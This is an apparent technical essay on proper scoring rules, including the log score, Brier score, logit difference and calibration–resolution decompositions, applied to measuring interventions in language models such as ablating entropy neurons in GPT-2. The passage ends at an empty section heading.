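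Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. If the first of two answers is correct with probability 0.7, assigning it any probability above 0.5 gives an expected accuracy of 0.7. No other probability scores better than the true one, but accuracy can't distinguish a model that assigns 0.51 from one that assigns 0.99.

Here are the expected scores for this example. Lower is better in the last two rows.

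| Measure | Reporting 0.7 | Reporting 0.99 | Best report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1 | Improper |
| Probability difference | 0.16 | 0.39 | 1 | Improper |
| Logit difference | 0.34 | 1.84 | None | Improper |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | Anything above 0.5 | Proper, not strictly |
| Log score | 0.61 | 1.39 | 0.7 | Strictly proper |
| Binary Brier score | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.7 | Strictly proper |

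Rank resembles accuracy because a model gets the best average rank by ordering the tokens by their true probabilities, even if the probabilities it assigns are wrong. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove that scores based only on position are never strictly proper, and that ties can make them improper. Ties cause this problem when rank is the number of tokens with a higher logit than the answer, because a model that gave every token the same logit would put every answer at rank 0, the best possible.

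### What this means for localization

Logit difference can still be useful for finding which components cause an output, even though it isn't a proper scoring rule. Propriety concerns which forecast gets the best score, but a researcher who patches 144 heads is comparing their effects, not looking for the best forecast. A measure can track a cause well even if maximising it would be a mistake.

*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) treats logit difference explicitly as a readout. Before intervening, it fixes two tokens, the reference answer and the strongest rival in the clean run, and predicts how the intervention will change the gap between their logits. This gap is meaningful even when the model answers incorrectly. Fixing the rival also prevents the measure from switching to a different token during an experiment.

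A measure can localize well even if it doesn't score predictions. *Weight Patching* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions, compared KL divergence with the similarity between an internal activation and a reference vector. The two measures highlighted nearly the same attention heads and neurons, although the evidence for this match is mainly plots. Propriety also doesn't explain why Zhang and Nanda found a sharper peak for factual recall with probability than with logit difference, since both are improper.

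Whether a measure is proper matters when researchers optimise it. An early version of ACDC maximised logit difference, and some of the circuits it found had a larger logit difference than the circuit found by hand. This is to be expected, because logit difference has no maximum.

Whether a metric is a proper scoring rule also matters when researchers use the score to judge how good the model's predictions are. Head 10.7 looks harmful when measured by logit difference on IOI prompts, although it helps the model predict ordinary text.

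The usefulness of a strictly proper score depends on the outcomes used to compute it. In the IOI templates, "Mary" is always correct, so the score is best when the model assigns "Mary" a probability of 1. Interventions trained with cross-entropy on a chosen answer can therefore overshoot, even though cross-entropy is strictly proper.

### Rescaled scores

Meteorologists also rescale their scores into skill scores, which give 0 to a reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain, and 1 to a perfect forecast. Loss recovered similarly gives 0 to the ablated model and 1 to the clean one. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

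Averaging loss recovered over positions is not a proper scoring rule, because the denominator at each position depends on which token comes next. Suppose token A comes next 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and zeroing an activation adds 2 nats of loss when A occurs but only 0.5 when B does. Losses on A are then divided by 2 and losses on B by 0.5, so their weights in the average become 0.7/2 = 0.35 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The expected score is highest when the model gives A a probability of 0.35/0.95, or about 0.37, although the true probability is 0.7.

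Averaging the losses over a large corpus before dividing avoids most of this distortion, because the denominator then barely depends on any one token. Gneiting and Raftery cite Allan Murphy's similar 1973 result for the Brier skill score, that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

### The entropy and divergence of a score

Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can't know which outcome will occur. The expected penalty for this ideal forecaster, S(r, r), is the score's entropy. The divergence is the extra penalty for reporting f instead of r:

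d(f, r) = S(f, r) − S(r, r)

A score is proper exactly when its divergence is never negative. The log and Brier scores have these entropies and divergences:

| Score | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Log | −Σᵢ rᵢ log rᵢ | KL(r‖f) |
| Brier | 1 − Σᵢ rᵢ² | Σᵢ (fᵢ − rᵢ)² |

The entropy of the binary Brier score, p(1 − p), forms an arch when plotted against p. The tangent to the arch at p = 0.7 gives the penalties for reporting 0.7. Its height at p = 1, 0.09, is the penalty if the event occurs, and its height at p = 0, 0.49, is the penalty if it doesn't. The expected penalty is the tangent's height at the true probability r. Every tangent lies above the arch except where it touches, so reporting r gives the lowest expected penalty. For any report, the gap between its tangent and the arch at r is the divergence.

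Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under mild conditions, every proper score comes from a curve or surface of this kind, and that a strictly curved one gives a strictly proper score, so there are infinitely many strictly proper scores. For accuracy, counted as an error rate, the arch becomes two straight lines that meet at 0.5. A tangent to either line runs along its whole length, so every report on the same side of 0.5 gets the same expected score.

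KL(P‖Q) is the log score's divergence when the clean model P is treated as the true source of the text and the intervened model Q as the predictor. KL(Q‖P) reverses these roles.

The Brier score's counterpart is the squared distance Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)², which is the same in both directions. Reinhard Selten considered this symmetry desirable and proved that only the quadratic score has it, as Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, recounts. (The quadratic score is the Brier score with its sign reversed and a constant added.)

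Total variation distance does not come from a proper scoring rule, so no way of scoring observed tokens gives an average excess penalty equal to the total variation between Q and the text distribution R. Waghmare and Ziegel note that, in a large family of distances that includes total variation, only KL comes from a proper scoring rule. A researcher can still calculate the total variation between P and Q, because both are fully known.

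### Rare tokens

The log and Brier scores can penalize the same change in a small probability very differently. Suppose an intervention cuts the probability of the token that occurs from 0.01 to 0.0001. The log penalty rises by log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The binary Brier penalty rises from 0.9801 to 0.9998, an increase of about 0.02.

The difference between the log and Brier scores remains after averaging over outcomes. If the token's true probability is 0.01, reporting 0.0001 adds 0.036 nats to the expected log penalty and 0.0001 to the expected binary Brier penalty. Reporting 0.51 for an event with a true probability of 0.5 adds 0.0002 nats to the expected log penalty and 0.0001 to the expected Brier penalty. The two errors are about equally bad by the Brier score, but the first is about 180 times as bad by the log score.

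*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) considers an event with a true probability of 0.001, similar to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before one struck in 2009. The Brier score favors a forecast of 0 over any forecast above 0.002, because 0 is closer to the true probability in absolute terms. Under the log score, a forecast of 0 has an infinite expected penalty. *The problem with the Brier score* gives a similar example, in which a forecast of 0 beats 1/4 when the true probability is 1/10, and concludes that the score can't be trusted to choose between forecasts. Serafini and colleagues take the milder view that the choice of score should depend on how people will use the forecasts.

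*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 100 labels, in which the target distribution assigns 0.901 to one label and 0.001 to each of the others. A model that assigns probability 1 to the first label has an infinite expected log penalty, but its expected Brier score, expressed as a reward, is 0.802, only slightly below the 0.812 it would get by matching the target.

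At any position in a text, almost every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 is improbable. An intervention that removed a model's knowledge of rare names or technical terms could therefore leave the average Brier score almost unchanged.

### For and against the log score

The main argument for the log score is that it depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred, a property called locality. With more than two outcomes, it is essentially the only proper score with this property. Earlier proofs assumed that the score was a differentiable function of that probability, but McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that this assumption is unnecessary.

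Log penalties also have a direct interpretation, since their sum over a passage is the passage's negative log probability. If an intervention adds 3 nats to that sum, the passage becomes exp(3), or about 20, times less probable under the model. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues that nonlocal scores have no comparably meaningful interpretation and recommends always including the log score.

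The Brier score isn't local, so it can get worse even when the correct word becomes more probable. Suppose the next word is "Mary". The clean run gives "Mary" a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of words, for a Brier penalty of about 0.36. The intervened run gives "Mary" 0.45 and "John" 0.55, for a penalty of 0.605. The log score, which depends only on the probability of "Mary", improves by 0.12 nats.

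Bickel notes that students would probably find such grading unfair, but for an interpretability researcher, the new confidence in "John" may be worth detecting. The Brier score is still an unreliable way to detect changes among the other tokens. When "Mary" and "John" swapped probabilities in the story about the cashier, the Brier score would have stayed the same, as cross-entropy did.

The main argument against the log score is that its penalty has no upper limit, so one confident error can dominate an average. Suppose an intervention lowers the log penalty by 0.1 nats on each of 99 tokens but cuts the probability of the hundredth from 0.1 to one in ten million. That token adds 13.8 nats, so the average penalty rises by 0.04 nats. The full Brier penalty cannot exceed 2 per token. If a probability rounds to zero, the log penalty is infinite, and software usually replaces the zero with a small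 constant. A constant of 10⁻⁷ gives a penalty of 16 nats, while 10⁻¹⁵ gives 35.

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) raises the concern that people will overreact after losing a huge number of points on a few confident mistakes. This concern doesn't apply when researchers only measure a finished model, but a few such mistakes can still distort the model's average score.

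The log score also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.8 instead raises the expected log loss by 0.028 nats, and reporting 0.6 raises it by 0.022. Either error raises the expected binary Brier score by 0.01.

The Brier score is practical for language models because they already calculate every token's probability. Shao and colleagues used it to train translation and summarisation models and to fine-tune LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters. They report that changing only the loss function substantially improved the generated text. This shows that the Brier score is a workable training objective, but not that it is better for measuring interventions.

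The true distribution gets the best expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule, but different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. In practice the rankings are often close. Bickel analysed five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers per question. The rank correlation between quadratic and log scores was 0.991 for whole exams and as low as 0.906 for single questions. In Bickel's simulations the correlation fell as the number of possible answers rose from two to eight, so close agreement on four-option questions is weak evidence that the rankings would also be close for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

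## Splitting a score into calibration and discrimination

When an intervention makes a strictly proper score worse, the model's probabilities have moved away from the truth, but the score doesn't show how. The model may still separate likely cases from unlikely ones as well as before but assign probabilities that are too high or too low, or it may have lost the information that separated them. These two possibilities would lead a researcher to very different conclusions about what a component does.

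Weather forecasters discovered the limits of single-number scores early. In 1884, J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of a set of tornado forecasts were correct (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). But tornadoes are rare, so a forecaster who never predicted one would also have had an excellent record. The Brier score is much harder to exploit, but a poor score has two possible causes. The forecaster may be stating the probabilities badly, which a conversion table can fix, or may lack information, in which case only better observations or a better model will help. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) traces attempts to separate the two problems back to the 1960s. In 1973, Allan Murphy published the three-part formula that forecasters still use.

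### Murphy's decomposition

Suppose a forecaster uses only a few different probabilities, f₁, f₂, … . Let wₖ be the share of cases in which the forecast is fₖ, let ōₖ be the fraction of those cases in which the event occurs, and let ō be the fraction over all cases. Among the cases with forecast fₖ, the average binary Brier penalty is

ōₖ(1 − fₖ)² + (1 − ōₖ)fₖ² = (fₖ − ōₖ)² + ōₖ(1 − ōₖ)

The first term on the right is the extra penalty for forecasting fₖ instead of ōₖ. The second is the penalty that would remain if the forecast were ōₖ.

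Next, average over all the groups. The mean of ōₖ is ō, and the mean of ōₖ² is ō² plus the variance of ōₖ, so the second term averages to

Σₖ wₖōₖ(1 − ōₖ) = ō(1 − ō) − Σₖ wₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

Putting the two together gives Murphy's result:

Brier score = Σₖ wₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

or, in words, reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

The reliability term measures miscalibration. It is zero when every forecast probability matches the frequency of the event among the cases given that forecast, and larger values are worse. Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010), in *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory*, remark that "unreliability" would be a more accurate name. The resolution term measures discrimination, and larger values are better. It is zero if the event is equally common whatever the forecast. The uncertainty term is the score of a forecaster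 who always gives the event's overall frequency, and it depends only on the outcomes.

If the clean run and the intervened run predict the same event on the same text, the uncertainty term is the same for both. Any change in the Brier score therefore equals the change in the reliability term minus the change in the resolution term.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) shows that the same three terms can be computed from the scores of three sets of forecasts: the original forecasts, a recalibrated set in which ōₖ replaces each fₖ, and a reference set that always gives ō. Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated score, resolution is the reference score minus the recalibrated score, and uncertainty is the reference score. The reliability term is therefore how much a researcher could improve the score by remapping the model's probabilities,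 and the resolution term is how much better the remapped forecasts would score than a constant forecast of ō.

### Two interventions with the same Brier score

Suppose a text contains two equally common kinds of context. The next word is "Mary" 90% of the time in the first and 10% of the time in the second. The clean model gives "Mary" these probabilities.

Intervention A makes the model less confident, so it gives "Mary" a probability of 0.7 in the first kind of context and 0.3 in the second. Intervention B makes the model treat 6.7% of the contexts of each kind as the other kind. Of the contexts that the model now treats as the first kind, 93.3% really are, so "Mary" comes next in 0.933 × 0.9 + 0.067 × 0.1 = 0.846 of them. "Mary" comes next in 0.154 of the contexts that it treats as the second kind. Suppose the model's probabilities under B match these two frequencies.

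| | Clean run | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.846 and 0.154 |
| Observed frequencies | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.846 and 0.154 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.846 |

Both interventions raise the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13. A worsens only calibration, so replacing 0.7 with 0.9 and 0.3 with 0.1 would restore the original score. Under B, only discrimination gets worse, and no remapping of the probabilities can lower the score, because they already match the frequencies. Accuracy, computed by predicting "Mary" whenever its probability is above 0.5, doesn't change under A.

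If these were ablations of two attention heads, the first head would seem to set the model's confidence and the second to carry information about the context. The two heads would look equally important to the same prediction if we measured only the Brier score.

Calibration is a property of averages, as B shows. In each context the true probability of "Mary" is 0.9 or 0.1, so all of B's forecasts are wrong, and those in the misplaced contexts are badly wrong. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a more extreme case with the same two frequencies. A model that ignores the context and always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, has no resolution, and gets a Brier score of 0.25.

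The clean model in this example is calibrated, but real models often aren't. If the clean model is overconfident, as in the earlier three-token example, an ablation that corrects the overconfidence improves the score without giving the model new information about which word comes next.

### Other proper scores and the KL version

Murphy's algebra is specific to the squared penalty, but the split isn't. Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score divides in the same way, for any finite number of outcomes. (Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had derived the result for yes-or-no events in 1982, which Bröcker learned only while writing the paper.)

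The proof uses a score's entropy and its divergence d(f, r), where f is the report and r the truth. Let fₖ, ōₖ and ō now be whole lists of probabilities or frequencies, one entry for each outcome. Among the cases with forecast fₖ, the average penalty is the entropy of ōₖ plus d(fₖ, ōₖ). A forecaster who always reports ō would get the entropy of ōₖ plus d(ō, ōₖ) in the same cases. Averaged over all groups, this constant forecaster's penalty is simply the entropy of ō. The average entropy of the groups is therefore the entropy of ō minus the average of d(ō, ōₖ), and substituting this gives

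average score = Σₖ wₖ d(fₖ, ōₖ) − Σₖ wₖ d(ō, ōₖ) + entropy of ō

The order of the terms is the same as in Murphy's formula: reliability, resolution, uncertainty. For the log score, the divergences are KL divergences:

log loss = Σₖ wₖ KL(ōₖ‖fₖ) − Σₖ wₖ KL(ōₖ‖ō) + entropy of ō

*Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* presented this version to meteorologists, partly to make the log score more popular. Weijs and colleagues interpret the terms as amounts of information. A user starts with the uncertainty of the overall frequencies. The resolution term measures the correct information the user gains from the forecast, and the reliability term measures the wrong information, which recalibration removes.

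In the example, the entropy of the overall frequencies is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The clean run's resolution is 0.368 nats, which leaves a log loss of 0.325. Intervention A keeps that resolution but adds 0.116 nats of miscalibration, for a log loss of 0.441. Intervention B reduces the resolution to 0.264 nats and adds no miscalibration, for a log loss of 0.429. The two interventions tie on the Brier score, but A increases log loss slightly more than B does, by 0.116 nats compared with 0.104.

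Bröcker explains why no general rule determines which is worse. One forecast is sufficient for another if someone could imitate the second using only the first and random numbers. A sufficient forecast always has at least as much resolution as the other. Here, randomly relabelling 6.7% of A's forecasts and then changing the stated values would produce B's, so A is sufficient for B. But A is miscalibrated, which can outweigh its advantage in resolution by an amount that depends on the scoring rule.

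Logit difference, the logit of the outcome that occurs minus the logit of the one that doesn't, separates the two interventions more sharply, but in a misleading direction. Its average falls by 1.08 under A and by 0.58 under B, which makes A look nearly twice as damaging, even though only A's damage could be repaired with a two-line conversion table.

Weijs and colleagues also note that each term of the Brier split approximates the matching KL term to second order, but that the two reliability terms differ sharply for forecasts near 0 or 1. Suppose a third intervention made the model forecast only 1 or 0. The Brier reliability term would be only 0.01, a quarter of A's, while the KL term would be infinite, because "Mary" sometimes follows a forecast of 0.

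The KL version connects with the earlier result that the expected change in cross-entropy is KL(R‖Q) − KL(R‖P). Charpentier and Fernandes Machado divide the distance from the truth into two parts, which for the intervened run are

average KL(R‖Q) = miscalibration + information lost between context and forecast

They call the second part the grouping term. It arises when contexts with different true probabilities get the same forecast, as the misplaced contexts do under B. Only a model that keeps more information can reduce it. The rest of the loss is the entropy of the next token given the context, which no intervention changes.

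A similar split works for KL(P‖Q) on a yes-or-no event, with the clean model's probabilities replacing the true ones. A researcher would group the positions by their probability under Q and average the clean probabilities in each group. The divergence between that average and Q is the part that remapping Q could remove. This needs no observed tokens. In the example, the mean KL(P‖Q) is 0.116 nats under A and 0.104 nats under B, and remapping could remove all of it under A but none under B. Under A, the KL is 0.116 nats in every context, whereas under B it is 0.012 nats in the 93.3% of contexts that the model still places correctly and 1.38 nats in the others.

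### Reliability diagrams

Forecasters usually plot calibration before they quantify it. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of an event against its forecast probability, and a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. A histogram underneath often shows how many cases each point represents.

The clean run in the example has points at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9). Under A, the points move to (0.3, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.9), so a line through them is steeper than the diagonal, which indicates an underconfident model. An overconfident model gives a line shallower than the diagonal. Under B, the points move to (0.154, 0.154) and (0.846, 0.846), still on the diagonal but closer to the middle.

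Siegert points out that both of Murphy's terms are weighted averages of squared vertical distances in this diagram. Reliability uses the distances from the points to the diagonal, and resolution uses the distances from the points to a horizontal line at the overall frequency.

Resolution doesn't depend on the horizontal position of the points, so it can be high for a forecaster who is consistently wrong. A verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, says a forecast system has resolution if it separates one type of outcome from another, even if the forecasts themselves are wrong. Suppose an intervention reverses the clean model's answers, so that "Mary" gets 0.1 where its frequency is 0.9, and 0.9 where its frequency is 0.1. Accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, and the Brier score rises to 0.73. Resolution is still 0.16, so Murphy's formula counts the whole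 loss as miscalibration. This is technically right, since swapping the two probabilities would repair everything, but a researcher who took it to mean that only the model's confidence had changed would miss that its answers had reversed.

### From a vocabulary to a yes-or-no event

The formulas above require groups of cases with the same forecast. A language model's predictive distribution almost never repeats, so researchers can't group positions by the whole distribution. They can instead choose a single event, such as "the next token is Mary", and study only its probability.

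The event has to be the same in both runs. Using "the clean run's top token comes next" for both ensures this. If each run used its own top token instead, an intervention that changed the top token would also change the event. The uncertainty terms would then differ, and the change in the score would no longer come only from reliability and resolution.

Even a forecast of a single probability rarely repeats exactly. If every forecast in a sample is different, each group contains one case and ōₖ is either 0 or 1, so the recalibrated forecasts match the outcomes perfectly. The reliability term then equals the whole Brier score and the resolution term equals the uncertainty, however good the forecasts are. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, call such a decomposition degenerate and show the effect with a related score for forecasts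 of amounts. For one-day rainfall forecasts at Frankfurt Airport, exact grouping attributed the entire score of 0.75 to miscalibration, while three other methods attributed between 0.08 and 0.18 to it.

### Bins

The traditional solution is to sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and treat the forecasts in each bin as equal. The result can depend heavily on where the bin edges fall. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew reliability diagrams for daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, over one summer. For one forecasting method, using 9, 10 or 11 equal bins produced drastically different diagrams from the same data.

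Wide bins can also hide miscalibration. Suppose half the forecasts in a bin are 0.6 and the event follows 80% of the time, while the other half are 0.8 and the event follows 60% of the time. The average forecast and the observed frequency are both 0.7, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated even though every forecast in it is off by 0.2. Narrow bins avoid this but contain few cases, so their frequencies are noisy.

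Binned terms don't add up exactly to the Brier score. Siegert explains that the usual calculation replaces each forecast with the average forecast in its bin, so it decomposes the score of a slightly different set of forecasts. Calculating the terms as differences between scores removes the mismatch, because it uses the score of the original forecasts.

The choice of recalibration method matters more. Siegert's example has 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before, with a Brier score of 0.139. Recalibrating with five bins gave a reliability term of 0.022. A logistic curve fitted to minimise the Brier score gave 0.010. The same kind of curve fitted by maximum likelihood barely improved the score, which would put the reliability term at about 0.001. With so few forecasts, we can't tell which value is closest to the truth.

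### Bias in small samples

More bins produce more apparent miscalibration even if the forecasts are perfect. The observed frequency in a bin with nₖ cases varies by chance around the true one, rₖ, with variance rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ. The reliability term squares the distance between forecast and observed frequency, so this noise always adds to it. For perfectly calibrated forecasts and N cases in total, the expected reliability term is

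(1/N) Σₖ rₖ(1 − rₖ)

with one term in the sum for each occupied bin.

Suppose the clean model's forecasts vary slightly around 0.9 and 0.1, enough to fill 20 narrow bins. With 100 cases, the reliability term would average about 0.018, almost half of the 0.04 by which intervention A really worsens the score. With 500 prompts, a common size for an interpretability experiment, it would average 0.0036, and with a million tokens it would be negligible. Rare events are an exception, because a sample of a million tokens may contain only a few dozen forecasts above 0.5 for a particular name.

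*A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* shows that reliability is overestimated and uncertainty is underestimated in small samples. The error in resolution can go either way, since noise in the bin frequencies raises it and noise in the overall frequency lowers it. The paper proves that no unbiased decomposition exists and offers one with smaller biases.

*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) explains that the uncorrected terms overstate how much recalibration could improve the score, because part of the apparent miscalibration is noise that won't recur in new data. A researcher could therefore conclude that an intervention damaged only the model's calibration when recalibration couldn't undo all of the damage.

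Comparing two runs on the same text removes some of the bias. In the two-group example, with one bin per group, the bias in the reliability term is 0.18/N for both the clean run and A, so it cancels in the difference. For B it is 0.26/N, so 0.08/N remains when B is compared with the clean run. If an intervention spreads the forecasts over many more bins, much less of the bias cancels.

### Isotonic regression

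Dimitriadis and colleagues replace hand-chosen bins with isotonic regression, which assumes only that the event doesn't become less frequent as the forecast rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the best recalibration under this assumption. It sorts the cases by forecast and starts with each outcome, 0 or 1, as its own block. It then merges adjacent blocks whenever the first has a higher average than the second, until no such pair remains.

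For example, take forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second outcome is higher than the third, so they merge into a block with an average of 1/2. This average is still higher than the fourth outcome, so all three merge, with an average of 1/3. The recalibrated forecasts are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1. The blocks serve as bins with edges determined by the data.

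The three terms then come from the scores, as in Siegert's version. Reliability is the original Brier score minus the recalibrated score (0.193 − 0.111 = 0.082), and resolution is the reference score minus the recalibrated score (0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139). Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that, for any proper score, the terms from this method always combine to give the original score, and neither reliability nor resolution is ever negative. With continuous forecasts, the mean squared error of the estimated frequencies shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/3), so ten times as much data reduces it by a factor of about 4.6. With a fixed number of bins, the estimate generally doesn't converge to the right curve.

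The rain forecasts for Niamey show what the split can add to a ranking. The uncertainty term was 0.244. The last column subtracts the reliability term from the Brier score, which gives the Brier score that recalibration would achieve on the same data.

| Forecasting method | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather model, raw | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
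| Past rainfall frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| European weather model, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.189 |

The raw weather model scored worst, worse even than always forecasting the overall frequency of rain. But it had the second-best resolution, and recalibration would move it from last place to second. These are estimates from 86 days, so the last column is probably too optimistic for every method.

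The six-case example shows where the optimism comes from. The algorithm recalibrates forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 to certainty based on only two cases. Dimitriadis and Puke consider isotonic regression prone to overfitting for this reason, and recommend instead fitting a straight line, which has only two parameters, from forecasts to outcomes. They also derive significance tests for the resulting terms. A line would correct intervention A exactly, but it would not fit a curve that bends, such as that of a model whose probabilities are good in the middle of the range and overconfident at both ends.

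Their tests can find differences that the total score obscures. In surveys of expected US inflation, professional forecasters had better average scores than consumers, but the difference was usually not significant. The two groups were similarly well calibrated, but the tests found a significant difference in discrimination. The total score combined discrimination with calibration, which contributed mostly noise to the comparison.

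Isotonic regression has a second weakness when its assumption fails, that is, when the event doesn't become more frequent as the forecast rises. In the earlier example, where the intervention reversed the model's answers, the event becomes less frequent as the forecast rises, so the algorithm merges everything into one block at 0.5. Reliability is then 0.48 and resolution is 0, compared with 0.64 and 0.16 by Murphy's formula. Many researchers would prefer the isotonic result, since a model with reversed answers hasn't kept its ability in any useful sense. But two researchers using different methods can attribute the same damage to different causes. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes that violations of the assumption appear as flat segments in the reliability diagram, so a long flat stretch is worth checking against a binned version.

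### Testing the recalibration on new data

A direct way to limit overfitting is to fit the recalibration on one part of the text and measure the scores on another. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend this, but their results on a dataset of German loan applicants show that it isn't always enough. On new data, recalibration improved the log loss of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55, but worsened that of a random forest from 0.52 to 0.63 and that of the two models' average from 0.52 to 0.75. The Brier scores changed by only about 0.01. A likely explanation is that the fitted curve assigned a few probabilities close to 0 or 1, which the log score penalizes heavily when they are wrong. In an experiment on interventions, a recalibration that worsened the score would make the estimated reliability term negative. Siegert prevents this by allowing "no change" as one of the possible recalibrations,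 so that the term is never below zero.

Recalibration can also remove most of a model's discrimination. An earlier study, which judged methods by calibration error alone, found that histogram binning was the best way to recalibrate image classifiers. This method replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined that finding. Averaged over seven classifiers on a dataset with 100 classes, binning each class separately cut the reliability term by more than 90%, but it also cut the resolution term by more than 80%, and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. One reason may be that each class is correct only 1% of the time, so a bin can easily mix confident predictions with near-zero ones. The problem could be worse with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

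Isotonic regression kept accuracy at 77.0%. Its flat segments still give some different forecasts the same value, which slightly reduced resolution. Resin recovered the lost resolution by drawing sloping lines between the segments. This smoothed version, with the probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, had the best Brier score of all the methods.

Researchers also need to estimate how much of a measured difference is due to chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw bands around the diagonal that show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve would stray in a sample of the same size. The bands assume that the cases are independent, or at least interchangeable. Tokens from the same document are neither, because a name or topic that the model predicts poorly tends to recur. Treating every token as a separate case would make the bands too narrow, so researchers should resample whole documents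 instead.

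## Interventions that change a model's confidence but not its ranking of tokens

In the earlier example of two interventions with the same Brier score, one changed only the model's confidence. Ablating certain neurons in real language models has nearly the same effect. Researchers call them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the predictive distribution, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how spread out the distribution is. Ablating these neurons barely changes accuracy or rank, and it can change average cross-entropy almost as little.

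### How entropy neurons work

A neuron here is one hidden unit of a feedforward layer. It multiplies a fixed vector, its output weights, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. In 2023 Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons in GPT-2's final layer with large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. This was odd, because training penalises large weights and should have shrunk any that did nothing. Wes Gurnee and colleagues later found the same neurons and named them, and Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

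GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix maps some directions in the residual stream to nearly zero. Stolfo and colleagues ranked 768 directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them and found that the amplification drops close to zero at around number 755. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to the dozen or so directions after that. This hardly changes the logits directly, but it lengthens the residual stream vector. The final normalisation divides the whole vector by a scale, s, that grows with its length, so the rest of the vector shrinks, and all the logits shrink with it.

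Suppose a neuron adds a vector three-quarters as long as the rest of the residual stream and at right angles to it. The total length rises by a factor of √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25, so every logit falls to 80% of its value. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "Mary", "John" and "her", the probabilities change from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07. The ranking stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.52 to 0.68 nats. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 1.25, which divides every logit by 1.25, would have the same effect.

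To find candidates, Stolfo and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between a neuron's output weights and each token's column in the unembedding matrix, then took the variance across tokens. A low variance means that the neuron adds about the same amount to every logit, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. They selected neurons with low variance and large weights.

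These neurons may help explain Xu's finding that changes along the directions the unembedding matrix amplifies least can be unusually harmful. Such changes have little direct effect on the logits but still affect all of them through the normalisation.

### Total and direct effects

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced one neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss at each token. They did this in two ways. In the first, the normalisation scale s responded to the ablation as usual, which gives the total effect. In the second, they held s at its clean value, which gives the direct effect:

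total effect = average of |clean loss − ablated loss|

direct effect = the same average, with s fixed

The share of the effect that passes through the normalisation is then 1 − direct/total.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the direct and total effects were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, but the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect for six entropy neurons. Roughly 80% of the effect passed through the normalisation in LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, about as much as in GPT-2 small, but only 30 to 40% did in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, may contribute to the difference. Of two otherwise identical versions of Pythia-160M, the one trained with dropout had more directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero.

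Direct logit attribution, which calculates each component's contribution from a single run, also holds s fixed, so it would assign an entropy neuron almost no importance.

### A hedge against confident mistakes

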